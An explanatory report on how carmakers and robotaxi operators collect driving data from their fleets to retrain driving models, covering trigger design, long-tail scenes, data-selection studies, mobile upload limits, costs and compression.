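# Retraining driving models on data from cars in use: how the data loop works and what limits it

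## What the data loop is and why carmakers want one

A data loop is the cycle in which a carmaker or robotaxi operator selects sensor data from vehicles in everyday use, uploads it, checks and labels it, retrains a driving model on it and sends the new model back to the vehicles. The vehicles that feed one loop are its fleet. The industry also calls the loop a "data engine" or "data flywheel", and both names appear in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). Companies build these loops because a large share of their models' failures come from individually very rare situations, and a big fleet in ordinary use meets more of those situations than engineers could stage or seek out.

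### Driving models and who supervises them

A driving model is one or more neural networks that turn readings from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (laser distance sensors), into something the vehicle can act on. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Chen and Yang, 2023) distinguishes two designs. In a modular system, a perception model detects and tracks vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and lane markings. A prediction model estimates where moving objects will go, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end model replaces most of that chain with one network, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into control commands.

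When a modular driving system fails, an engineer can usually find the part responsible, but errors accumulate from one part to the next (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*). Training all the parts together reduces this accumulation but makes failures harder to trace. Some systems compromise by training all the parts towards one objective while keeping intermediate outputs such as detected objects. The design also affects what a data loop has to produce. A perception model needs labels on objects, while an end-to-end model mostly needs examples of good driving and fewer labels for intermediate outputs.

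Developers disagree about how far to trust a single network. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes moving from many specialised models to a few large ones. It still keeps a separate layer on the vehicle that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo repeated the argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), where it criticised competitors that rely on one end-to-end system.

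Who is responsible while the model drives matters just as much. The usual scale runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the vehicle drives itself everywhere. Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer and control speed, but a human must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle needs to pay attention. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4, including those that Hyundai-owned Motional began using to carry Uber customers in Las Vegas in December 2026 (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*).

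### Once round the loop

Suppose a car with driver assistance switched on approaches a lorry tyre lying flat in its lane. The model's training data contained hardly any tyres in that position. The model does not detect the tyre and plans to drive straight on, so the driver swerves.

The carmaker first has to find out that this happened. Cars produce far more sensor data than they can transmit, so each one carries triggers, which are rules or small models that pick out the stretches worth keeping. A trigger could respond to a sudden swerve or to a mismatch in shadow mode, in which a model runs on the vehicle without steering or braking so that engineers can compare its outputs with what happened. Here, the model's path crosses the tyre and the driver's goes round it. A robotaxi has no driver to compare with. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company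 instead uses a model called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor behaviour.

The car then sends the clip to a server over the uplink, which is usually much slower than the downlink. The car may have to wait for a good connection before sending it.

Software and people check the data when it arrives. A camera may have been dirty or out of sync with the others, or the car may have swerved for a reason unrelated to the road.

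The next step is labelling. For a perception model, the label gives the tyre's position and outline in every frame. Large, accurate offline models that are too slow to run in a car do much of this work. Xu and colleagues recommend saving human labellers for the rare and dangerous cases. For an end-to-end model, the useful label is a better path, and Waymo generates improved alternative behaviour from the events that its Critic flags.

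Retraining on one clip changes little, so engineers first gather as many similar clips as they can. They also mix in earlier data, a practice called replay, because a network that trains only on tyres can get worse at everything else. Each round of the method in *DriveFoundry* (2026) uses the latest failures to correct the training data, then trains on the corrections together with the previous data. Waymo's best models are too big to run in the vehicle, so it trains a large "teacher" model and transfers its abilities to a smaller "student" that can run on board.

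Testing must show that the new model avoids tyres and has not started braking for harmless patches of tar. Much of this testing happens in simulation, where the surrounding traffic can react to the model. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it deploys safety-relevant software. Waymo has still had to recall software because its cars drove past stopped school buses.

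The EU and many other markets require type approval, which is permission to sell a vehicle type, and later changes to the driving software can also need approval.

Finally, the cars download the new model wirelessly as an over-the-air update, without a workshop visit. Every car that runs the model gets the correction, including the great majority that have never encountered a tyre on the road. The search then begins again, because the new model has different weak points. Xu and colleagues observe that a scene loses its training value once the model can handle it.

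### The long tail

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures. In *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for eleven categories of such scenes, including construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris such as furniture or animals on the road. They used a mixture of hand-written rules and AI models that interpret video. The search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that as ordinary driving, which left 0.03% of the original miles.

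At that rate, a test driver who covers 200 miles in a day would record about 100 metres of long-tail driving across all eleven categories. Debris was among the three largest categories in the published dataset, but a tyre lying flat in the lane is only one sort of debris. The exact share of long-tail driving depends on Waymo's definitions and the cities where it drives. Another company would get a different share, but it would hardly be large enough to make test drives an efficient way of finding tyres.

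Test drives have a second weakness, which more miles would not fix. Zachary Greenberger, who runs the driving-data company Nexar, says in CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars* that professional drivers get into fewer "crazy situations" than inexperienced ones. Simulation helps with the variations once someone knows that tyres are a problem, but it is worse at revealing the problem. Xu, Cui and colleagues also warn that simulated scenes need careful calibration to stay close to real behaviour.

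Fleet mileage alone doesn't solve the long tail of rare driving situations. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) repeats an estimate that fully dealing with the long tail would take more than 1,000 billion miles of driving data. Tesla's supervised system was covering roughly 29 million miles a day by late April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At that pace, reaching 1,000 billion miles would take about 94 years. The estimate is loose, but it explains why so much of the engineering goes into choosing what to record. Rarity alone is a poor guide to that choice. Xu, Cui and colleagues argue that the most valuable scenes expose an ambiguous decision or the limits of what the model can do, and many rare scenes do neither.

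### Customers' cars and operators' cars

Customer-owned and operator-owned fleets supply quite different data. Tesla had delivered 9.2 million cars by the end of March 2026 and had 1.28 million active subscriptions to its supervised system, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Electrek's mileage figure works out to about 23 miles per subscription per day. Each car sends back only a little of what its sensors record. The owner parks it at home, often without a fast connection, and has a say in what data it sends.

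Waymo has far fewer cars than Tesla but drives each one much more. It had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in early November 2026, according to the investor-research firm Sacra, and was driving about 6 million driverless miles a week later that month, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That is around 1,500 miles per vehicle per week, roughly nine times the daily use of a Tesla subscriber's car. Every vehicle carries lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Waymo decides what it records. Robotaxis also return to depots, where they can unload their recordings by cable while they charge. A depot that Uber has leased in Houston will have 40 chargers and 15 maintenance bays, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). Waymo's weakness is coverage, because its whole fleet drives about a thirtieth of the miles that Tesla's supervised system does, and only in a small number of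 cities.

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether supervised miles can stand in for driverless ones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data. Tesla's fleet has since passed that mark, but Electrek saw no reason to think that the number by itself brought Level 4 any closer. Waymo claims that nothing replaces miles with no human in charge, because a supervising driver heads off situations before they develop. Each company is arguing for the kind of fleet it owns. Supervised miles work very well for a case like the tyre, because the driver's swerve marks the model's failure and demonstrates the right response. Waymo has the stronger argument about recovery, because supervised miles can't show how the model would have got out of trouble if nobody had taken the wheel.

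### From Tesla's "fleet learning" to the plans of 2026

Tesla brought the idea to public attention in October 2015, when it released its Autopilot steering system. Fehrenbacher (2015), in *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, reported Musk's promise that "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Musk called each driver an "expert trainer". The cars had one forward camera, a radar and twelve short-range sensors, and sent data over a permanent wireless connection. Tesla trained and tested its algorithms itself and put them into later software, so the cars did not learn directly from one another.

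A year later Tesla announced that every new car would have the cameras and computer for full self-driving, with the software to follow (reprinted in CleanTechnica, *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, 2016). Until then the system would run in shadow mode to gather data on when it might have prevented or caused an accident (Chapman, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, 2016). Full autonomy fell years behind Tesla's promise, but the data plan held up better. By 2024, Li and colleagues described a Tesla cycle in which cars look for scenes that resemble a recorded failure.

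Carmakers generally began by recording as much data as possible and evaluating it later on servers. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes a shift from this approach to one in which gaps in the existing dataset determine what the vehicles record next.

Hyundai (2026) announced a data loop at an investor day on 26 August. The part already in customers' hands covers the infotainment system and voice assistant in the Grandeur saloon, not driving. By the end of 2026, Hyundai intends to have Atria AI, which WardsAuto (2026) describes as an in-house end-to-end system, gathering data on unexpected road situations in the Korean city of Gwangju. It plans to follow this in 2028 with its first mass-produced car with "Level 2+" assistance, an industry label for more capable systems that a driver still supervises. It also plans to open a 100-megawatt data centre with room for more than 50,000 AI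 chips from 2029. Hyundai's group sells over seven million vehicles a year and expects data from them to improve the model quickly. That depends on Hyundai, Kia, the software subsidiary 42dot and Motional agreeing on common sensors so that they can pool their recordings, a step Tesla never had to take. Park Min-woo, head of the group's self-driving work, calls this pooling a "data union" in The Korea Times' *Hyundai's self-driving chief highlights execution over development*.

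Uber wants to supply driving data without building the model. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and in January 2026 it announced a project to collect road data for its robotaxi partners, which it plans to charge for eventually. It first planned to put sensor kits on cars belonging to some of its 50,000 fleet partners, the people and firms that own several vehicles and manage their drivers. Uber then said it would also deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5s during 2026, for partners including Avride, Waymo and WeRide, according to S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. Each car carries 14 cameras, 8 lidars and 9 radars, and together the 500 cars should collect data over about 2 million miles a month, according to Gadget Review's *Uber's Fleet Of 500 Data-Collection Vehicles To Hit the Road This Year*.

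If Waymo's 0.03% held on Uber's routes, those 2 million miles would contain about 600 miles of long-tail driving. Greenberger, whose company also deals in driving data, told CBS News that Uber would need hundreds of thousands of sensors on the road soon to be useful to its partners. Uber's technology chief told the same outlet that access to real-world data is now the biggest bottleneck in autonomy, though Uber sells such data and has an interest in making that claim.

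Four obstacles limit all these loops, whoever owns the cars. Bandwidth restricts what a vehicle can send. Data validation, which means checking that a clip and its label are right before a model trains on them, takes more work as the fleet grows. Cybersecurity matters because an attacker could tamper with the data coming in or with the software going out to every car at once. Integration is difficult because a carmaker's fleet contains many variants, each with its own combination of sensors, computer and software version, and a model that works on one may not even run on another.

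## How a vehicle decides what to record

Discarded sensor data cannot be recovered, so engineers have to decide in advance what their triggers will look for, often with only a few examples of it.

### Tesla's trigger classifier

Tesla holds a European patent on one way for a vehicle to decide what to record. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a trigger that engineers can build from a few hundred pictures. The patent goes back to a 2018 application, and its main example is a tyre lying in the road.

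The engineers first collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 pictures of roads with and without tyres. That is far too few to train a driving network, but the trigger relies mostly on what the cars' existing network has already learned. The engineers run the pictures through a copy of that network and save the numbers that one of its inner layers produces, known as features, which are a compressed description of the scene. They then train a small classifier to separate the features of the tyre pictures from the rest. The classifier can be a small neural network or a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of examples.

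The finished trigger can be tiny. If the inner layer produces 1,024 numbers, the trigger can consist of 1,024 weights and an offset. The car multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and the offset, and gets a score between −1 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 counts as a probable tyre. To choose the layer, engineers can train triggers on several and compare each trigger's accuracy with the computation it needs. Earlier layers are worth testing because they can carry detail that the driving task doesn't need. For example, a network's final output might be 32 numbers where the layer before it has 64.

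A high score alone may not trigger an upload. Engineers can add conditions on place, time of day, road type or steering angle, or require that the driver has recently switched off the automated driving. They can also limit repeats, for example to one capture every 30 minutes, or to the highest-scoring picture from the same place within ten minutes. Without such a limit, a car stuck behind a lorry loaded with tyres could keep sending nearly identical pictures.

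The car sends the pictures over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, along with metadata such as the score, time, location, speed, steering angle and whether automated driving was on. The metadata can also identify the versions of the driving network and the trigger, so engineers know which combination produced a clip. After the upload, a person or a more accurate model discards the pictures that contain no tyre.

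Tesla can send out a new trigger without changing the core driving software because the trigger only reads what the driving network already computes and doesn't affect steering or braking. It works whether the automated driving or a human is in control, and a bad trigger mostly causes useless uploads and uses some computing time. According to Karpathy, a fleet could begin collecting pictures of cobbled streets within minutes of receiving a trigger for them. A car might store 50 to 100 triggers and run 20 to 40 at a time, swapping them as it goes.

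A trigger that reads the driving model's features works only with that model, because its weights are specific to those features. When a new driving model arrives, the old triggers stop working and engineers have to train replacements.

A company's cars may not work the way its patents describe. Karpathy said in a 2021 talk that Tesla had 221 manually implemented triggers running on about a million cars, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. It is unclear how many of them were classifiers of the patented kind. Tesla ran its new camera-only model in shadow mode, looked at the model's wrong predictions, adjusted the triggers to fetch similar scenes, and retrained the model. It repeated this cycle seven times. The resulting dataset held six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes. The clips ran at 36 frames a second,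 according to Shapiro's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*.

### Two families of trigger

*From Big Data to Fast Data* divides triggers by what they take as input. A data-intrinsic trigger looks only at the current data:

T_I : Ω → {true, false}

Ω stands for everything the sensors could record. The trigger takes one item from it and gives a yes or a no. Its authors, at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, split this family into three:

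- Rule-based triggers apply a condition to raw signals. A crash recorder that saves its data when deceleration passes a limit works this way.
- Semantic triggers respond to the meaning of a scene, such as a detected object or a match with a written description. Tesla's tyre classifier fits here.
- Error-based triggers respond to a gap between expected and observed behaviour. Shadow mode belongs here, and so do the fault codes that a car's diagnostics store.

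A dataset-specific trigger also takes into account the dataset already collected, D:

T_D : D × Ω → ℝ

A dataset-specific trigger outputs a real-valued score for how much a new item would add to the existing dataset D, and a further rule has to turn that score into a decision. After the first few thousand tyres have been collected, a data-intrinsic trigger still gives an ordinary tyre the same answer as the first, while a dataset-specific trigger should give it a lower score and give a higher one to a tyre half buried in snow.

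Carmakers mostly work with the first family. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) reports that industrial practice relies on filters such as disengagements, collisions and risky manoeuvres. The Fast Data paper adds that many triggers that look dataset-specific are only partly so. An anomaly detector learns what is normal from a dataset, but that definition then stays fixed in the car until the next retraining. If the detector flags a new kind of scooter, it will keep flagging it until then, however many clips of that scooter the server already holds.

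Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, tried out a trigger that adapts as it goes. Their test car drove for 20 minutes and took 1,356 images, and the aim was a collection balanced by the number of vehicles in each picture. A detector counted the vehicles. The software kept a running average of the counts and of their spread, and after a warm-up period it kept each image with probability

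1 − exp(−d²/2),

where d is the distance of the image's count from the average, in standard deviations. An exactly average image has no chance of selection, one at a distance of one standard deviation has a 39% chance, and one at two has 86%. The trigger kept 817 images, 39.8% fewer than plain recording, and a standard measure of imbalance (the coefficient of variation) fell from 0.73 to 0.54.

The experiment measured balance, but nobody retrained a model on the 817 images to see whether it drove better. The running average also updates on every image the car sees, including those it doesn't keep, so it reflects what the car has seen more than what the dataset contains. Images with more than 17 vehicles stayed scarce because a trigger can't keep scenes the car never encounters. The researchers ran a second version of the rule on 6,000 artificial data points, and it came much closer to an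 even spread by keeping only 877. It did so partly by rejecting every point beyond a set distance from the average, which makes it a poor choice for collecting rare events because it discards the most unusual points.

Some triggers compare a scene only with what the car has recently seen. *ARGUS* (2026) gives each scene a novelty score of one minus the cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point the same way) between its features and a moving average of earlier ones. The car's transmission rate depends on this score and the quality of the connection. The old average keeps 95% of its weight at each step, so an observation loses half its influence after about 14 more steps. Snow would therefore soon stop counting as novel for a car driving through it, even if the dataset on the server contained no snow.

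### Uncertainty and disagreement

A trigger can also keep scenes in which the driving model is uncertain, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible paths instead of favouring one. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) distinguishes this uncertainty, which depends on the particular model, from novelty, which depends on how far a scene lies from the labelled data. A model can be uncertain even at a familiar kind of junction. An uncertainty trigger can also miss a novel scene, for example when the model mistakes a tyre for a patch of tar and confidently plans to drive over it.

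In shadow mode, a car can record scenes where the model disagrees with the driver. *Are All Data Necessary?* reports that Tesla stores such scenes. This is the best of the simple triggers for finding new problems because engineers don't have to know beforehand what the model gets wrong. But it is noisy, since drivers also change their minds about turns, pick a different but equally good lane, or drive badly. It also sends nothing to the server when the driver makes the same mistake as the model, or when the two happen to agree for different reasons.

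A second model can take the driver's place. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a training method run in the CARLA driving simulator, includes a trigger that fires when the car has stayed below 0.1 metres per second for 200 frames, about ten seconds, although the target speed from an "expert" model would have it moving. Another trigger fires when a predicted collision is less than a second away even with emergency braking. A third fires when that time is 1 to 1.5 seconds, but only if the system finds a safe alternative path in two of four consecutive frames.

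The remaining trigger responds to infractions such as collisions and running a red light, and it saves the two seconds before the event and the two after. This trigger is hard to reproduce on the road because a real car has no record of a red light its model missed, whereas a simulator registers every red light the car runs.

### Searching in plain words

Writing a trigger in code requires knowing the car's signals and software. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, let an engineer type a description instead. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of acting on such a description. In the first, a language model translates a request such as "I want data with more than 5 cars" into a small, restricted trigger language, and the car then runs ordinary detectors.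 In the second, the same model writes unrestricted program code that calls the same detectors. In the third, a vision-language model checks every picture against the request.

The researchers tested all three methods on 35 hand-labelled road images. The vision-language model did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.67. It found 75% of the matching images, compared with 76% for free code and 66% for the restricted language. The restricted language was the fastest and produced nearly the same trigger each time, with a similarity of 0.97 between two attempts, compared with 0.39 for free code. The vision-language model was the slowest and has to process the image again for every extra request, which is a serious drawback in a car with dozens of triggers and little spare computing power. The researchers attributed most of the errors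 to the underlying detectors and language model.

On a server, slow models are less of a problem. *Mcity Data Engine* (Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues, 2025) searched footage from fisheye cameras at junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for pedestrians and cyclists. A detection counted only if at least three of five models that accept written object names agreed on it. This removed 56.5% of the images because they contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and keeping only images with several of them raised the share removed to 99.34%. People then labelled 100 of the remaining frames, which roughly doubled the number of labelled pedestrians and cyclists. On a typical set-up of eight H100 chips, the system processes about 1.3 million images a day, or 15 a second, which is less than half the 36 frames a second that one Tesla camera produces.

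Xu and colleagues explain that Waymo searches for long-tail scenes with hand-written rules, which depend on automatic labels for objects, maps and tracks that Waymo has already added to the data. A car choosing clips as it drives does not have these labels.

Companies built such loops before language models made searching easier. Bogdoll and colleagues list NVIDIA's MagLev (2020) among early industrial examples. AIDE, an academic system from 2024, had a vision-language model describe each scene and compared the description with the list of known object classes to find new ones. People still had to review its predictions for every new class.

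### Four hundred events a day

All of these triggers perform worse than their test scores suggest because the events they look for are rare. Suppose one million cars each drive 40 km a day and encounter a tyre in the lane once per 100,000 km. The fleet then covers 40 million km and encounters 400 tyres a day. If the trigger catches every tyre but also raises one false alarm per 1,000 km, the cars upload 40,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of uploads show a tyre.

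One false alarm per 1,000 km is already a demanding standard. At 40 km/h, that distance takes 25 hours, during which a trigger that checks the scene twice a second makes 180,000 checks and can raise a false alarm on only one. A test on 35 images is too small to show whether a trigger is that reliable.

Raising the score threshold reduces false alarms but makes the vehicle miss some tyres. The shares of tyres caught in the second and third rows below are assumptions, but the pattern would be similar for other values.

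| False alarms | Tyres caught | Tyres uploaded per day | False alarms per day | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 km | 100% | 400 | 40,000 | 1% |
| 1 per 10,000 km | 70% | 280 | 4,000 | 6.5% |
| 1 per 100,000 km | 30% | 120 | 400 | 23% |

If each clip lasts ten seconds, watching every upload would take 112 hours a day in the first case and under an hour and a half in the third. The strictest setting still captures 3,600 tyres a month, which seems like plenty.

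A stricter threshold drops the tyres that look least like the few hundred pictures the engineers started with, because these score lowest. They are the tyres at night, in snow or half hidden behind another car. The driving model probably needs these most, and a dataset without them would make it look better than it is. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and have a larger model on the server filter the uploads, but the uplink leaves little room for false alarms. If each of Tesla's 221 triggers in 2021 had raised one false alarm per 1,000 km, a car driving 40 km a day would have sent about nine useless clips daily.

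A small fleet has the opposite problem, because it encounters few examples. Waymo's fleet drives 6 million miles a week, or roughly 1.4 million km a day, and at the same rate would encounter 14 tyres a day. It needs to catch most of them, but even the loosest setting would produce only about 1,400 false alarms a day to clear.

### Selected clips against random ones

Engineers can test whether selection helps by retraining the same model on selected clips and on the same number of random ones. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with Hydra-MDP, an end-to-end model that won a driving challenge in 2024. They started from 1,000 ten-second clips from the public OpenScene dataset and let each method add a set number of clips from a pool of 31,539. They scored the retrained model out of 100 on a fixed group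 of test scenes, using a combination of nine measures that included collisions and staying on the drivable road. Before any additions, the model scored 72.0.

| Clips added | Random | Most uncertain | Most varied | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

In this experiment, an uncertainty trigger would have been worse than recording clips at random. Adding the 4,000 clips on which the model was least sure of its path improved it by 1.5 points, while adding 4,000 random clips improved it by 8.4. A plausible reason is that a model spreads its probability widely where several paths are equally good, and the model has little to learn from such scenes.

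Choosing varied clips worked much better. The "most varied" method, coreset selection, picks clips that together cover as much of the range of features as possible. MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, sorts the pool into groups, here by city, and runs small training trials to estimate how much each group improves the score. The gain from adding n clips of a group follows the curve a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), where a is the maximum gain from that group and τ sets how quickly the gains diminish. MOSAIC then adds one clip at a time from the group with the largest expected next gain. It began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh after about 500 clips, and took few clips from Las Vegas until the other cities offered little further gain. With about 720 clips, it matched the result of random selection with 4,000.

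Most of that advantage comes from variety, though. At 4,000 clips, coreset selection beat random choice by 3.3 points and MOSAIC beat it by 3.9, and the 0.6-point difference is not large given only two training runs per method. MOSAIC also uses extra compute to run its trials, and it assumes that clips from one group don't change the value of clips from another.

The same researchers ran a variant that skipped the grouping and added the clips on which the existing model drove worst. This variant did about as well as the full method up to about 800 added clips, then fell behind. So a model's failures are a better guide to which clips to add than its uncertainty, at least until the worst clips start to resemble one another. A car on the road can't score the model's driving this way, because the score depends on knowing where everything around the car really was, so the nearest substitute is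 the driver's disagreement with the model.

The gain from selection also depends on the pool of clips. When Dimlioglu and colleagues repeated the test on Navtrain, a dataset already filtered for difficult scenes, MOSAIC's lead over random choice was 1.6 points at 1,600 clips. Unfiltered fleet driving is probably less eventful than either dataset, which would favour selection. But the tested methods could compare every clip in the pool before choosing, whereas a trigger has to accept or reject each one as it comes.

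Novelty scores need more careful tests than they usually get. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) trained a small add-on to a general-purpose video network from Meta. The add-on predicted the network's features for clips with half the picture hidden, and clips it predicted badly counted as novel. It was trained on routine driving from nuScenes, a public dataset, then tested on picking out the noteworthy clips from a mixture of nuScenes and two other datasets. Its average precision was 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50.

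But nearly all of the noteworthy clips came from the other two datasets, which used different cameras. The score mainly reflected which dataset a clip came from. When Pavuluri and colleagues took both kinds of clip from nuScenes, average precision dropped to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for guessing. They tested one network and one way of hiding the picture, so other novelty scores may do better. Still, in a fleet with several vehicle variants, a score like this could rank clips from cars with a new camera at the top, whatever the cars were driving past.

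A simple classifier trained on the same features with a modest number of labels reached 0.50. Tesla's patent describes a similar design, with a small supervised classifier on top of a network that is left unchanged. A few labelled examples of what engineers want seem to be more useful than a general measure of how unusual an input is.

### What a trigger cannot find

A trigger like Tesla's needs little extra computation because it reuses the features of the deployed network. Its main weakness is that it can find only what those features distinguish. If the network gives almost the same features to a tyre lying flat and a patch of tar, no choice of trigger weights can reliably tell them apart, and lowering the threshold to catch the tyres would also bring in the patches of tar. The trigger therefore fails on the objects that the network confuses, which are the ones the driving model most needs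 new data on.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem of missed detections. Bogdoll and colleagues tested twelve models on labelled images before choosing five. The best found 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists, and three gave no usable result. The shares found by the chosen five add up to 160%, and a person counts only if at least three of the five detect them, so the vote can have found at most about 53% of the pedestrians and cyclists in those images. These misses are a serious problem if the missed people all look alike, though they hardly matter to someone who only wants a hundred crowded frames.

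One way to recover a distinction that is missing from a network's final output is to read an earlier layer, which has discarded less of the image and may still contain it. Karpathy's patent allows for this. The probe in *Asleep at the Wheel* gives the idea some support, because it found useful information in the network's features that the novelty score had failed to extract. But that network was trained on general video, and one trained only to drive may keep less information.

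The patent's other remedy uses location. If a number of cars, say three or ten, report a tyre at the same slip road, the server can have every passing car send pictures, even when that car's own score is too low. This collects views that the trigger misses, such as a tyre that is half hidden or seen from an odd angle. The method works only for objects that stay in place, and some car has to spot the object first.

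Signals that don't pass through the network avoid this weakness. A swerve, sudden braking or the driver switching the system off triggers a recording however badly the model has misread the scene. These signals are the best remedy for customers' cars, and a good reason to keep simple rules running alongside the more sophisticated classifiers. They don't help a driverless fleet, which has no human driver to react. An operator such as Waymo has to keep far more of its data and search it with larger models than a car could run, though those models probably misread some scenes too, if not the same ones.

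A random sample has no blind spot of this kind, but it is nearly useless for collecting tyres. In the example fleet, 40,000 random ten-second clips a day would cover about 4,400 km at 40 km/h, and a tyre would turn up roughly once in three weeks. Random clips are better for checking how often a trigger misses something common, such as cyclists, because a day's sample contains enough cases to count.

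## Getting the data off the vehicle, or training without it

After a trigger fires, the car holds a recording that is usually too big for its connection. A Full HD colour camera recording 1920 × 1080 pixels per frame, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, produces about 1.5 gigabits per second before compression. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), sending one hour of this uncompressed video would take more than six days.

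Ten-second clips are more manageable but still large. Clips in Tesla's 2021 dataset average 1.5 gigabytes (GB), which would take 20 minutes to upload at 10 Mbit/s. Tesla's cars probably sent less than that, because the stored dataset may also hold unpacked frames and labels beside the original video. The stored clips can't be raw recordings, though, because a single uncompressed Full HD camera running at Tesla's 36 frames a second would fill 2.2 GB in ten seconds, and each clip covers several cameras.

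### Mobile speeds and prices

Ten megabits per second is a realistic upload speed to plan for. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) measured upload speeds on American 5G networks below 10 Mbit/s in almost 70% of measurements and below 40 Mbit/s in 90%. Speed tests run by phone users give similar results. The worldwide average for mobile uploads was 14.78 Mbit/s in December 2025 (TechAfrica News, *UAE Tops Global Mobile Internet Speeds, Libya Lags Behind*, 2026), and the British median for 2025 was 8.21 Mbit/s (Computer Weekly, *UK mobile improves but digital divides persist*).

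Upload speeds also vary a lot within one country. On British 5G that still relies on a 4G core network, 18% of uploads ran at less than 2 Mbit/s and 30% at 20 Mbit/s or more, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom study examines UK speed and coverage of 4G and 5G mobile* (2025). At 2 Mbit/s, a 1.5 GB clip takes 100 minutes to upload, which is longer than most car journeys.

A car can upload faster in good conditions. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove a test vehicle around Minneapolis at 16 to 65 km/h and sent as much data as they could through three networks. Uploads averaged 47 Mbit/s on AT&T, 72 on Verizon and 78 on T-Mobile, while downloads averaged between 263 and 570. Operators reserve most of the transmission time for downloads because they build their networks for phones, which mostly download.

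Cars in the same mobile cell also share its uplink. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) treats the number of vehicles one cell can serve as the deciding question for steering cars from a server, which requires each image to arrive within about a tenth of a second. A data loop can avoid congestion much more easily because its uploads can wait until three in the morning. It is limited by the total volume of data and the price of sending it.

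Broadband Genie's *Global Mobile Data Price League 2026* (2026) averaged 3,446 consumer tariffs in July 2026. One gigabyte cost $0.60 in the United States, $0.49 in China, $0.46 in Germany, $0.27 in the United Kingdom and $2.52 in Switzerland. At the American price, uploading a 1.5 GB clip would cost $0.90. Carmakers buy data in bulk under unpublished contracts and probably pay less.

With one trigger that raises a false alarm every 1,000 km, the imaginary fleet of one million cars from the previous section would upload 40,400 clips a day, or 61 terabytes, for about $36,000. That is $13 million a year, which a large carmaker could afford. With 221 such triggers, each car would upload about nine clips a day, totaling 13 GB and taking three hours to send, and the fleet's bill would be about $8 million a day. According to a Berg Insight estimate reported by I-Connect007, the average connected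 car used 6.2 GB of mobile data in all of 2025, about half of what each car in this example would use in a day.

### Compression

Cars compress video before sending it. A codec such as H.264 stores an occasional complete frame and, for the frames in between, mostly the changes. Fezeu and colleagues allow 8 Mbit/s for one camera, and the uncompressed stream would need nearly 190 times as much. *AdaptAV*, a system that retrains a car's object detector on a server, used H.264 to shrink 286 GB of Waymo's footage to 4.2 GB (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026).

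Lidar data has no accepted compression standard. A single scan from a 64-beam sensor contains about 120,000 points and takes up 3.2 megabytes (MB), according to Bullo, Ashtari Gargari and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data*. At ten scans a second, that is 256 Mbit/s. They compressed the scans with Draco, an open-source tool from Google that rounds each point's coordinates to a chosen number of bits. Rounding to 14 bits reduced the average scan to about 200 kilobytes (KB), and rounding to 11 bits reduced it to about 70 KB. Rounding to 10 bits merged about 70% of the distinct points with others, and Bullo and colleagues judged the result too degraded to use.

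Their pipeline can also label every point with a neural network and drop those that belong to the road and the background. At 14 bits, this halves the scan to 98 KB. Dropping buildings, vegetation and traffic signs as well leaves about 17 KB, less than 1% of the original.

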